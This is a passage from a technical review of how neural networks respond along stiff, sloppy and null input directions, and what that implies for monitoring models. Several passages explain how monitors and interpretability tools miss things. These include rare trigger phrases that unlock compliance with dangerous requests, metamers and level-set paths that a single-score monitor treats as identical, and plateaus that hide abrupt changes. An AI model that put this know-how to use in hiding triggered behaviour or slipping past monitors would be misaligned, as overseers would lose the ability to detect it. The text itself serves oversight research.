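A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the lens alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

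Removing the strongest lens directions had similarly selective effects. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgments of whether a text was positive or negative.

### Which directions the lens prefers

Ostrow and colleagues published a theory of the lens in October 2026. Averaging the Jacobian shrinks inconsistent effects, so the lens should favor directions whose effects are large and consistent within and across texts. A document's topic is a good candidate, but part of speech is not, because it changes from word to word.

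In tests of four open models on texts not used to compute the lens, the top lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. The effects became steadily smaller and less consistent further down the ranking. Other ways of choosing directions, including two that select for slow or predictable patterns, gave much less orderly results. The directions of highest variance also had surprisingly large effects, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens directions after the first five.

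They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences governed by three hidden states, for which they could calculate the right ranking in advance. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in every run when they differed only in how long they lasted, and in nearly every run when they differed only in how fast they rotated through a cycle.

The theory explains why the lens part can account for so little of the variance. The lens picks out directions with consistent effects, regardless of how much the activations vary along them, because changing that variance leaves the Jacobians the same. The lens part could therefore account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it, so the theory is compatible with the 10% limit but does not predict it.

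The lens's focus on consistent effects is also a weakness for safety work. If a direction matters only after a rare trigger phrase, the many prompts without the phrase will dilute its effect, and the lens may miss it. Ostrow and colleagues suggest modified lenses for finding effects that change quickly from token to token, but they have so far tried these only on artificial sequences.

The theory has limits. Ostrow and colleagues tested the open models at only one layer each. They also analyzed the mean Jacobian's main directions, whereas Anthropic's experiments used combinations of lens vectors for particular words. A competing explanation treats the lens as approximately the best linear prediction of the output from the activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that this explanation wrongly assumes that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

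### Sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2

Sparse autoencoders, another popular way to look for features, are small networks that learn to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions seem to correspond to recognizable concepts. If the language model uses them, moving an activation along one should change the model's predictions more than moving it along an arbitrary direction.

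The result depends on what counts as an arbitrary direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved the activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the next-token predictions, averaged over about two million tokens. For each token, they chose a dictionary direction not already active in the text. These directions always changed the predictions more than directions drawn uniformly at random.

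But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim generated random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference between two of them as a baseline. The dictionary directions sometimes had a larger effect than this baseline and sometimes a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions it used at once. Autoencoders that used fewer directions at once had directions with larger effects.

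Some of the autoencoders were trained to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations. Their directions had no more effect than those of ordinary autoencoders, although one might expect them to matter most. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these directions are spread too evenly across the activation space and so miss the directions in which real activations vary most.

An earlier study by Heimersheim and a colleague used a different baseline, which moved the current activation toward a randomly generated activation. This also removes part of the current activation, which has a large effect by itself, so the baseline overstated the effect of random directions. Comparisons of sensitivity need baselines that match in both respects. Even then, an average can hide differences in how the effect grows, because the effect often stays small over a short range, called an activation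 plateau, before rising.

GPT-2 small is therefore not uniquely sensitive to dictionary directions. These directions may still be meaningful, but their larger effect compared with uniformly random directions is weak evidence that the model uses them.

### Variance, sensitivity and human meaning

These studies measure three properties of a direction that people often treat as one: how much the data vary along it, how sensitive the model is to it, and whether a person can say what changes along it. For any two of these properties, a direction can rank high on one and low on the other.

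| Pair | Case |
|---|---|
| Variance and sensitivity | In the artificial data with an offset and stripes, an offset of 1 gives the striped direction about 1,200 times the variance of the other, but the network almost ignores it. |
| Sensitivity and meaning | An image classifier responds strongly to the diamond pattern for "frog," in which people see no frog. |
| Variance and meaning | A short list of words describes the lens part of Claude's activations, but this part explains at most 10% of their variance. |

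The three overlap in practice. In GPT-2 small, random directions that matched the data's covariance had larger effects than uniformly random ones, and high-variance directions also had large effects in the four open models. One likely reason is that training barely tests the low-variance directions. But an auditor who examined only the highest-variance directions would miss most of what the lens finds in Claude, and one who examined only directions with obvious meaning would miss the diamond pattern.

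Eigenvectors can also obscure the features that make a model sensitive, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other and features need not be. Suppose a monitor has two outputs with gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The gradients point in similar directions and are equally long, so both features matter equally. But the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 1.8 and 0.2. The stiff direction lies along the average of the two gradients, and the sloppy one lies along their difference. Someone reading the spectrum might conclude that the monitor has one important feature and one minor one.

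### Sensitivity and cause

A stiff direction shows what would change a model's output, which may not be what produced it. Suppose a monitor scores a message by adding 10 points for each threat and 1 point for each insult. The stiff direction lies almost entirely along the number of threats. But if a message contains three insults and no threats, its score of 3 comes entirely from the insults. Explaining a particular output requires knowing both how sensitive the model is to a feature and how much of that feature is present.

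Interventions provide much better evidence than sensitivity alone. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed a component already present and produced the answer the new concept implied. Reversing the frequencies in the training images showed that a network's stiff directions depend on which features distinguish the classes. But the lens swaps failed on 30% to 46% of the two-step questions, so either the lens vectors captured those concepts poorly or the model also reached the answer in other ways.

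The second claim is therefore partly true. Stiff directions reliably show which small changes affect the output, and in image classifiers they often correspond to features that helped during training. However, they may not match concepts that people recognize, and they may blend several features. Identifying the cause of a particular behavior also takes a further test, such as removing or replacing the suspected feature and checking whether the behavior changes as expected.

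Stiff directions are most useful to an overseer for suggesting what a model might be relying on. If rude language dominates the AGOP of a monitor for dangerous requests, the developers should test the monitor on polite dangerous requests and rude harmless ones. If dangerous content is missing from the stiff directions, they should be concerned but not yet conclude that the monitor ignores it. The AGOP can miss a strong response to a rare combination of inputs, as in the example by Boix-Adsera and colleagues.

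## What models treat as the same input

A model responds strongly to input changes along stiff directions, weakly along sloppy ones, and not at all along null ones. Following sloppy or null directions over a distance leads to other inputs that the model treats as nearly or exactly the same as the first.

A null direction usually turns as the input changes, so it has to be recomputed after each step. Suppose a model outputs x² + y². At the point (1, 0), the output is 1 and the null direction runs along y. A straight step of length 1 in that direction leads to (1, 1), where the output is 2. But many tiny steps, each along the null direction at the current point, trace a circle where the output stays 1. The set of all inputs with the same output, like this circle, is called a level set.

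Small output changes along a sloppy direction can add up over many steps. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, measure a path by summing √(δᵀGδ) over its small steps δ. Their G uses plain distance between outputs, so the output cannot move further than this total. For example, if a unit step never moves the output by more than 0.001, a path 100 units long moves it by at most 0.1. If the total is zero, the two ends of the path belong to the same equivalence class, and the model gives exactly the same output for both.

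Some inputs have the same output even though no path of constant output connects them. For example, x² equals 1 at both 1 and −1, but every path between them passes through 0, where x² is 0. To find such inputs, researchers start from an unrelated input and adjust it until its output matches that of the original.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes inputs that produce the same activations at a given layer, the same logits, or only the same top-ranked class. Each condition implies the next. None of these is a flaw in itself, since a classifier should give the same answer wherever a cat sits in the picture. The invariance is excessive when a change to the input leaves the model's response the same but would lead a person to put the input in a different class.

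### Swapping the content of an image

Most classifiers lose information from layer to layer, which makes it hard to compute the inputs that share an output. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by building an invertible network. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backward recovers the image exactly. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, one for each class, and the others play no part in the classification.

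The team combined the logits of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first, so the network gave it the first photograph's probability for every class. This worked for almost any image. The network's top answer was wrong for 29.5% of test images, close to the 28.7% for VGG19, a standard network of the time. The team also found the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary non-invertible classifier, by adjusting images until their logits approximately matched.

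A simpler experiment shows that the network still had the information that its prediction did not use. An invertible network learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. Yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They then trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one did not use, and it did not make this mistake.

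Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy. It trains the logits to predict the correct class, but once some features are enough for that, it does not push the network to use the others. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the unused numbers while training the network to make this impossible. They prove that if the unused numbers carry no information about the class, the logits keep all the information about it even when the inputs change, provided that the change does not make the unused numbers informative again and meets one further condition.

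### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, followed level sets in ordinary classifiers. Their method starts from a photograph of, say, a goose and moves toward a photograph of a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in the label "goose" high.

1. Compute the difference between the current image and the terrier.
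2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for "goose".
3. Move some of the way along what remains.
4. Make a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose", because the level set curves.
5. Repeat, and stop if the confidence falls by more than a chosen amount.

The method works because step 2 removes only one of the roughly 150,000 directions in which the two photographs can differ.

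The experiment used about 1,000 photographs with five target images each. For ResNet-50, the final images differed from the targets by a root-mean-square error of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two brightness levels out of 255. People would see a terrier, but the network still classified the image as a goose. The straight line from the original photograph to the final image worked as well as the path the method took, with confidence in the original class averaging 0.96 along such lines, compared with 0.99 for the original photographs. Results were similar for DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

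The final image is also an ordinary adversarial example, a photograph of a terrier with a tiny change that makes the network answer "goose". Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out that one image can be both kinds of failure, depending on the starting photograph. Because the change is tiny, the level set of "goose" comes very close to the real photograph without necessarily containing it. When Balasubramanian and colleagues continued the straight line slightly beyond the final image, the confidence fell rapidly.

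Ordinary attacks lack the connection to the goose. For 1,000 pairs of photographs, the team used a standard attack to alter the first so that ResNet-50 assigned it to the class of the second. Along the straight line between the altered photograph and the second photograph, the network's confidence in that class was high at both ends, but its median fell almost to zero in between. A large region of insensitivity therefore extends from a photograph almost to those of other classes, and small, well-chosen steps in stiff directions cover the remaining distance.

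### Metamers that people cannot recognize

The word "metamer" comes from perception research, where it refers to physically different stimuli that people perceive as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognize them.

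In one study, researchers recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at that stage nearly matched. They kept a generated image only if its activations were much closer to the original's than those of random pairs of natural images are to each other, on all three measures they used, and only if the network put it in the same class as the original. If two images produce exactly the same activations at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because each stage receives only the output of the previous one.

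People then sorted the images into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. They could recognize metamers from the early stages of ten vision networks, but metamers from the last stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. The same happened with two networks trained to recognize spoken words, and with vision networks trained without labels. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognize. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme invariance in several standard networks that process linked data.

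Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable for all the vision networks tested and most of the speech networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognized late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than natural images. Among adversarially trained vision networks, resistance to attack had no significant correlation with how recognizable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognized metamers much more often from the version with added filters that smooth the signal before each reduction in resolution.

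In these experiments, a search that starts from noise tends to end at more noise, probably because a level set with many thousands of dimensions contains far more images that resemble noise than images that resemble anything else. A person checking the images would spot the noise immediately. The altered photographs from Jacobsen and Balasubramanian are more worrying for an overseer because they contain a recognizable object that the classifier misses.

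### Whether different models ignore the same things

Feather and colleagues found that other networks, like people, usually failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard network. The metamers that people recognized well were also recognized well by other networks. Much of the invariance is therefore specific to each network. This matters for monitoring because a second monitor would add little if it ignored the same changes as the first. People might also have invariances specific to them, which nobody can compute. But Feather and colleagues note that changes in training and design reduced the networks' specific invariances, so these are not an unavoidable part of recognition.

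Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made images that matched the activations of several networks at once. When the images were matched at a late stage of the networks, other networks put 42% of them in the right class on average. In most of the team's earlier experiments, the figure was usually under 20%. Images from sets of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, stayed recognizable, but those from standard transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. The team used networks, not people, to judge how recognizable the images were.

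The largest comparison so far is by Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They fitted 80 image classifiers from 15 families of architectures to each predict activity in two visual areas of the human brain. They then made 9,000 metamers, each preserving the predictions of all the models in one family, and tested them on the other families. On their scale, an error of 0 means that a model's prediction did not change, and an error of 1 means that it changed as much as it typically would between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.413 in other families, which suggests that the families are insensitive to some of the same changes, but far from all of them.

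Metamers can also transfer better in one direction than the other. VGG metamers preserved other model families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers preserved VGG's predictions less well. The reverse was true of the MobileNet family. This suggests that a monitor like VGG would be a better second check than one like MobileNet. But Ono and colleagues caution that the difference may partly reflect how many models each family contains and how hard it was to match them. Their models also predicted brain activity rather than making decisions.

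Adding monitors with different architectures should help, but less than these results suggest if each monitor gives only one score. At a given image, a second score removes only one more of about 150,000 null directions. The metamers of Lukas and colleagues had to match whole layers of activations in several networks, which is a much stricter requirement.

### Equivalence classes in transformers

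Vision transformers also have very large null spaces. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied a version of CLIP that turns each image into 1,024 numbers. They measured how fast these numbers changed along 10,000 random null directions. Compared with these null directions, the numbers changed about 100 times faster along fully random directions and about 10,000 times faster along directions found by steering one image's output toward another's.

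Changes along those fast directions gave very different pictures, including a church, a cauliflower and a strawberry, nearly the same output as a photograph of a boy with a fish. Any classifier that uses only this output has to treat them all alike. As with the terrier, the changes to the pictures were too small to see, so most of the change in output came from stiff directions.

Benfenati and colleagues used an algorithm that follows the null directions. At each step, it computes G, picks a random eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero, and moves the input a short distance along it. A small transformer trained on handwritten digits still classified an image of an 8 as an 8 after 1,000 steps. When the algorithm followed active directions instead, the model's classification changed from 8 to 4.

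A text version of the experiment used a BERT model that detects hate speech. The algorithm moved the embeddings of eight hateful sentences along null directions for 1,000 steps, and the results were translated back into words. The model's confidence in the original class stayed roughly constant for the new sentences, and higher than when the algorithm followed active directions, but some of them still changed class. Null directions lead to points that correspond to no word, and the algorithm does not control the jump from such a point to a nearby word. This makes it much harder to find different prompts with the same effect than to find different images with the same effect.

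### Different prompts, different activations

A theorem about language models seems to contradict all this. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that these models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, and concerns the activations of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one.

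The proof looks at how the activations depend on the model's parameters.

1. Take two different prompts and the squared distance between their last-token activations. As a function of the parameters, this distance is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random parameters have no chance of landing on it.
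3. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters that separate the prompts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token in which they differ.
4. Training starts from random parameters, so at that point the activations differ with probability one. Gradient descent bends and stretches the space of parameters but does not squeeze a solid region into such a thin set, so the activations still differ after training.

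There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all of them at once. Someone could still break the rule deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found no pair with the same activations. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in three of the models.

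| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The team then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a match, although five pairs were highly similar. The theorem does not account for the rounding that computers do. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

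One can even recover the exact prompt from the activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so one can try tokens one at a time until the activations match, then move on to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues used this method to recover all 100 prompts they tested on GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds each on average. They needed the activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activations alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient way of doing so to future work.

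### Injective but insensitive

The theorem is compatible with sloppy and null directions because prompts are isolated points in embedding space. Consider the function x + √2·y, which has a null direction at every point. It is still injective when x and y must be integers, because √2 is irrational and so the null line through one integer point never passes through another. But distant inputs can have nearly equal outputs. The points (0, 0) and (99, −70) are 121 units apart, and their outputs differ by only 0.005.

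Injectivity guarantees that two outputs differ, and sensitivity measures by how much. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveats about rounding. So two prompts that always seem to get the same answer still give slightly different probabilities. Someone who sees only the answers may never notice the difference. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities is one millionth, telling the prompts apart takes on the order of a million sampled answers.

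The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues maps every image to a different list of numbers, but it uses only part of that list for classification. Its logits can therefore be identical for a goose and a dog. The network is excessively invariant even though it is injective.

### Reading activations instead of outputs

A direction in a language model's activations can be sloppy for the model's output but stiff for a probe. Suppose the activations include two numbers, a and b, and the model computes a logit as 5a + 0.001b. If b changes from 0 to 1 when a user asks for something dangerous, the logit changes by only 0.001, while the output of a probe that reads b directly changes by 1.

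Information that isn't needed to predict the next token may still help the model predict later ones. It may also remain simply because each layer adds to the existing activations and no later layer has removed it.

This helps an overseer who reads activations. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. Results from Beaglehole and colleagues are consistent with this. Their hallucination detectors used a model's activations to identify false answers, and did so much better than the model itself did when asked directly.

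But the activations contain no information about the user's request beyond what is in the prompt, so an overseer who can read the prompt gains at most a more convenient form of that information. Information can also be present but hard to use, like the message in an encrypted letter. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls activations a functionally lossless copy of the input, but leaves open how the recoverable information relates to the directions that the model uses for its predictions.

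Noise can also hide small differences. Nikolaou and colleagues' method is guaranteed to recover a prompt only if the noise in the activations is less than half the distance between the closest candidate tokens. If two candidates are 0.001 apart, noise of 0.0005 can be enough to confuse them. The activations themselves may also grow from layer to layer, so the growing distances in the table do not prove that recovery is more reliable from deeper layers.

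The choice of layer matters more for image models. A probe on a late layer cannot detect a change that earlier layers have removed, and the metamers of Feather and colleagues suggest that those layers remove much of what people see. Early layers retain more information, but it may be harder for a probe to use.

Finally, a probe that outputs a single score has null directions of its own. Like the earlier monitor that learned to ignore encoded text, it can miss information that is fully present in the activations.

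## How far a local measurement can be trusted

The sensitivity matrix describes how the output changes for very small steps away from one input, but even the smallest edit to a prompt is a jump in embedding space. Only an experiment can show whether a measurement at the original prompt predicts the effect of an edit.

### Rewording messages to a bank

Cavanagh and colleagues published such an experiment in November 2026. They started with 350 invented messages to a bank's chatbot, including routine requests, messages with typos or slang, and attempts to get into someone else's account. They chose 200 of these and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with one of its nearest neighbors in embedding space, such as "in" with "on" or "work" with "works". For Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 small, they measured how much each edit changed the probabilities for the first token of the reply, using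 a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They then checked how well the Fisher metric ranked each message's 50 edits by their effect. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over the 200 messages.

| Basis of the ranking | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.06 |
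| Fisher metric at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher metric at the edited message | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Average of the two | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher metric integrated along the path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

For Qwen3-0.6B, the metric computed at the original message was no better at identifying the most disruptive edits than plain distance between embeddings, which doesn't depend on how the model processes them. The metric was somewhat useful for GPT-2 small, where an average of 1.4 of the five edits it rated most disruptive were in the actual top five, compared with 0.5 by chance.

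To integrate along the path, Cavanagh and colleagues divided the straight line between the two messages' embeddings into five segments, computed the metric at the six segment endpoints, and combined the results into a total length. This nearly recovered the true ranking, so the local measurements describe sensitivity well at the points where the team took them. But sensitivity changes too much along the path for the measurement at the starting point to represent the rest.

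Computing the high correlations in the last row requires running the model on the edited message, so they are not forecasts. One ordinary run on that message would measure the effect exactly. Only the metric at the original message could save work, by ranking many edits without running the model on any of them, but it gave the weakest results of the four Fisher measurements.

### Higher sensitivity between tokens

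The next table shows how the predicted response to an edit changes along the path. Each number is a median, relative to the average response at the two ends.

| Share of the path covered | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (original message) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 3.80 |
| 60% | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| 100% (edited message) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Sensitivity is lowest at the real messages and highest between them, where the embeddings correspond to no word. Divergence grows with the square of the response, so in GPT-2 small, a small step near the middle of the path causes about 17 times as much divergence as the same step near the ends. A path along a direction that looks sloppy at one real prompt can therefore cross a much stiffer region before it reaches the next.

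The metric at the original message also systematically underestimated the effect of replacing function words, such as prepositions, pronouns and determiners. Replacing one of these was the most disruptive kind of edit in both models, and changing a word's ending was the least disruptive. On a scale from 0 for the mildest edit of a message to 1 for the most disruptive, function-word edits averaged 0.60 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.55 for GPT-2 small. The metric at the original message put them at only about 0.4, and integrating along the path corrected this error.

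In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B reply entirely in French, because it had been instructed to answer in the customer's language. This was the most disruptive of the 50 edits. The path measurement ranked it second, but the metric at the original message ranked it 26th. For this message, the metric's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the true ranking, which is worse than random guessing. A slight change to the embedding of "you" leaves it an English word, so the model's small response to that change does not predict a switch to another language.

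### Flat regions with sharp edges

Stefan Heimersheim's *Interim research report* (July 2024) describes rotating an early activation of the language model GPT-2 small toward random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then they changed quickly. Heimersheim called the flat region an activation plateau. Randomly generated activations with similar statistics had no such plateau, so the flatness is specific to the activations that real text produces.

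A local measurement can fail badly when the score follows a sigmoid curve. Suppose a monitor's score is sigmoid(10(x − 1)), where x is zero for the current input. The slope at zero is about 0.00045, so linear extrapolation predicts that a step of length 2 will change the score by about 0.0009. The actual change is almost exactly 1, the full range of the score.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured where the jump occurs. They moved early activations of GPT-2 small in steps of 0.5, up to a total length of 50, and recorded how far the final activations moved. The steepest rise came after a length of about 21 on average when they moved toward the activation of another text, and about 26 when they moved toward randomly generated activations. These are large changes, since a typical activation has a length of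 about 56.

*Activation plateaus* (2025) traces the effect to the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large. The experiments interpolated between the activations of two texts that differed only in their last token. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and spiked at the edges. Each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the edge between them steeper, so a Jacobian computed across many layers at a real input will tend to be small, even if a steep edge is nearby.

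A model's output changes abruptly between some pairs of texts and smoothly between others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the output changed almost linearly on the way from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust". Between "the end of the street was very" and "the end of the street was in", which call for different next words, the output stayed flat, jumped, then stayed flat again. Models with random weights had nearly linear responses. The jumps became steeper during training and were steeper in larger models, which suggests that local measurements may be a poorer guide to large edits in more capable models. The paper reports similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

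The sensitivity matrix might still predict when the output jumps if the jump happens once δᵀGδ passes some threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a version of this idea in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved early activations along pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of the two, and recorded how far the activations had to move to leave the plateau.

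A step that just reaches the edge has components x and y along two directions, each measured in units of that direction's own threshold. If the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, then x² + y² = 1. The data fit xᵖ + yᵖ = 1 better, with a median p of about 2.3 for concept directions and very close to 2 for random ones. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two concepts needs a step about 5% longer than x² + y² = 1 predicts. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 concepts, this error would grow to 35%.

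The cause of plateaus is still unclear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the model is correcting interference between concepts that share the same activations, but note that it could also have learned a more general robustness to noise. Under either explanation, the response at the center of a plateau does not show how far away the edge is.

### Rounding error

If long steps are unreliable, shorter ones can help until their effect falls below the computer's rounding error.

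In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how far local measurements can be trusted in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values of Llama's Jacobian ranged from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 615. With a step of 0.1, stiffer directions produced larger responses, as expected, but with a step of 10⁻¹⁰, stiff, sloppy and random directions all produced similar responses.

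The researchers distinguish three ranges of step length:

- The shortest steps have no effect at all, because rounding removes them.
- Slightly longer steps cause rounding differences that later layers can amplify, and these have little to do with the direction of the step.
- Still longer steps have effects larger than the rounding error, so the true sensitivities become visible.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the first range ended at a step length of about 10⁻¹⁰ along each of Llama's 4,096 singular directions, stiff and sloppy alike. It ends at longer steps with the coarser 16-bit numbers that many large models use.

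Averaging can remove much of the rounding error. In one direction, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, although the true maximum was 615. Averaging 100 runs with tiny random changes to the input brought the estimate close to 600.

Rounding is a bigger problem for sloppy directions because the response is smaller. Suppose rounding shifts the final activations by 0.0001. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶, the response is a thousandth of the step length, so a step of 0.1 produces a response of 0.0001, the same size as the rounding error. A longer step would produce a larger response but might leave the region where the quadratic formula holds. Some sloppy directions may have no step length that avoids both problems, so the smallest eigenvalues in a published spectrum are better treated as "too small to measure" than as exact values.

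This matters little to an adversary who takes large steps, except when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input until Llama's two most likely tokens had almost equal scores. Steps of 10⁻⁸ or less could then change which token came first, even along very sloppy directions. The probabilities hardly changed, but a system that always picks the top token would give a different answer.

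### Directions that change with the input

Even an accurate measurement at one input may not apply to another. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions and rewrites meant to keep the same answer. The rewrites changed the wording or grammar, or added irrelevant text. The team also presented the answer options in four different orders, which should not affect the answer either.

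The test included only questions whose original wording the model answered correctly in all four orders. Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 led to a wrong answer: 28 in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. A test that used a single order would have missed most of these 32 rewrites.

These 32 rewrites produced 37 failures, counting each order of the answer options separately. For each failure, the team computed how the rewrite had changed the output of one attention block and then undid that change. This restored the right answer in 16 of the 37 cases. Equally large changes in random directions restored it in 0 of 148 attempts, and changes in directions taken from other questions with the same correct letter restored it in 10 of 148. The direction of the change therefore matters, and the useful direction is mostly specific to the question. It may also be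 specific to the order of the options, since the team recomputed it for each order and did not test whether one direction would work for all four.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues ran the model on a rewritten question, took the last token's activation at layer 54 of 64, and inserted it into the model's run on the original question. This changed the correct answer's lead (its logit minus that of the strongest wrong answer) by 0.90 on average. Predictions from the gradient at the starting point were off by an average of 0.18, and integrating the gradient along the path reduced the error to 0.13.

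But the effect of rewriting the whole question differed from the effect of the inserted activation by 0.39 on average, about twice the gradient's error. A better approximation at one read point cannot remove this difference, because a rewrite also changes the activations at other positions.

The errors also tend to be largest when the model fails. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines language models that sometimes recover from corrupted inputs and sometimes fail. A linear prediction of the logits was close in both cases a quarter of the way from the clean activations to the corrupted ones, but at the full distance its errors were roughly four to eight times as large for the failures as for the recoveries. An average over all examples would understate the errors for the failures, which are the cases a safety test needs to predict.

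### Conditional behavior

An input feature can also have no effect on a model's output until a rare condition makes it important. A simple example is f = a·b, where a is 1 if a message contains a secret phrase and 0 otherwise, b measures how dangerous the request is, and f is how much the request raises the model's logit for complying.

The slope of f with respect to b is a. In every message without the phrase, a is zero, so b is a null direction and the model appears to treat dangerous and harmless requests alike. In a message with the phrase, a is 1, and the model becomes more likely to comply as the request becomes more dangerous.

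Measuring more ordinary messages would not help. If one message in 100,000 contains the phrase, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing none, and b would then be exactly null in the sample's AGOP. Even over all messages, the average squared slope along b would be only 0.00001, so b would still look sloppy.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss an effect. At a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes are zero. Adding the phrase to a harmless message leaves f at zero, and so does making the request dangerous without the phrase, but doing both raises f to 1.

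Second derivatives would reveal this particular interaction, because changing a changes the slope along b. But a nine-token message to GPT-2 small has 6,912 input dimensions, so there are almost 24 million pairs to check. Some other conditions can't be detected locally. For example, if f = max(a − 1, 0)·b and a can take any value, f stays at zero for every small change around a = 0. All its derivatives there are zero, so even a perfectly precise local measurement at that point could not show that b affects f once a exceeds 1.

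Products like a·b are common in transformers. Attention scores are products of two vectors computed from the activations, and many models have gates that multiply one signal by another. *Activation plateaus* notes in its discussion that attention weights can also saturate. When one token's score is far below the others, its weight is close to zero, and small changes to the score have almost no effect. The information that token carries is then sloppy until another change raises its score.

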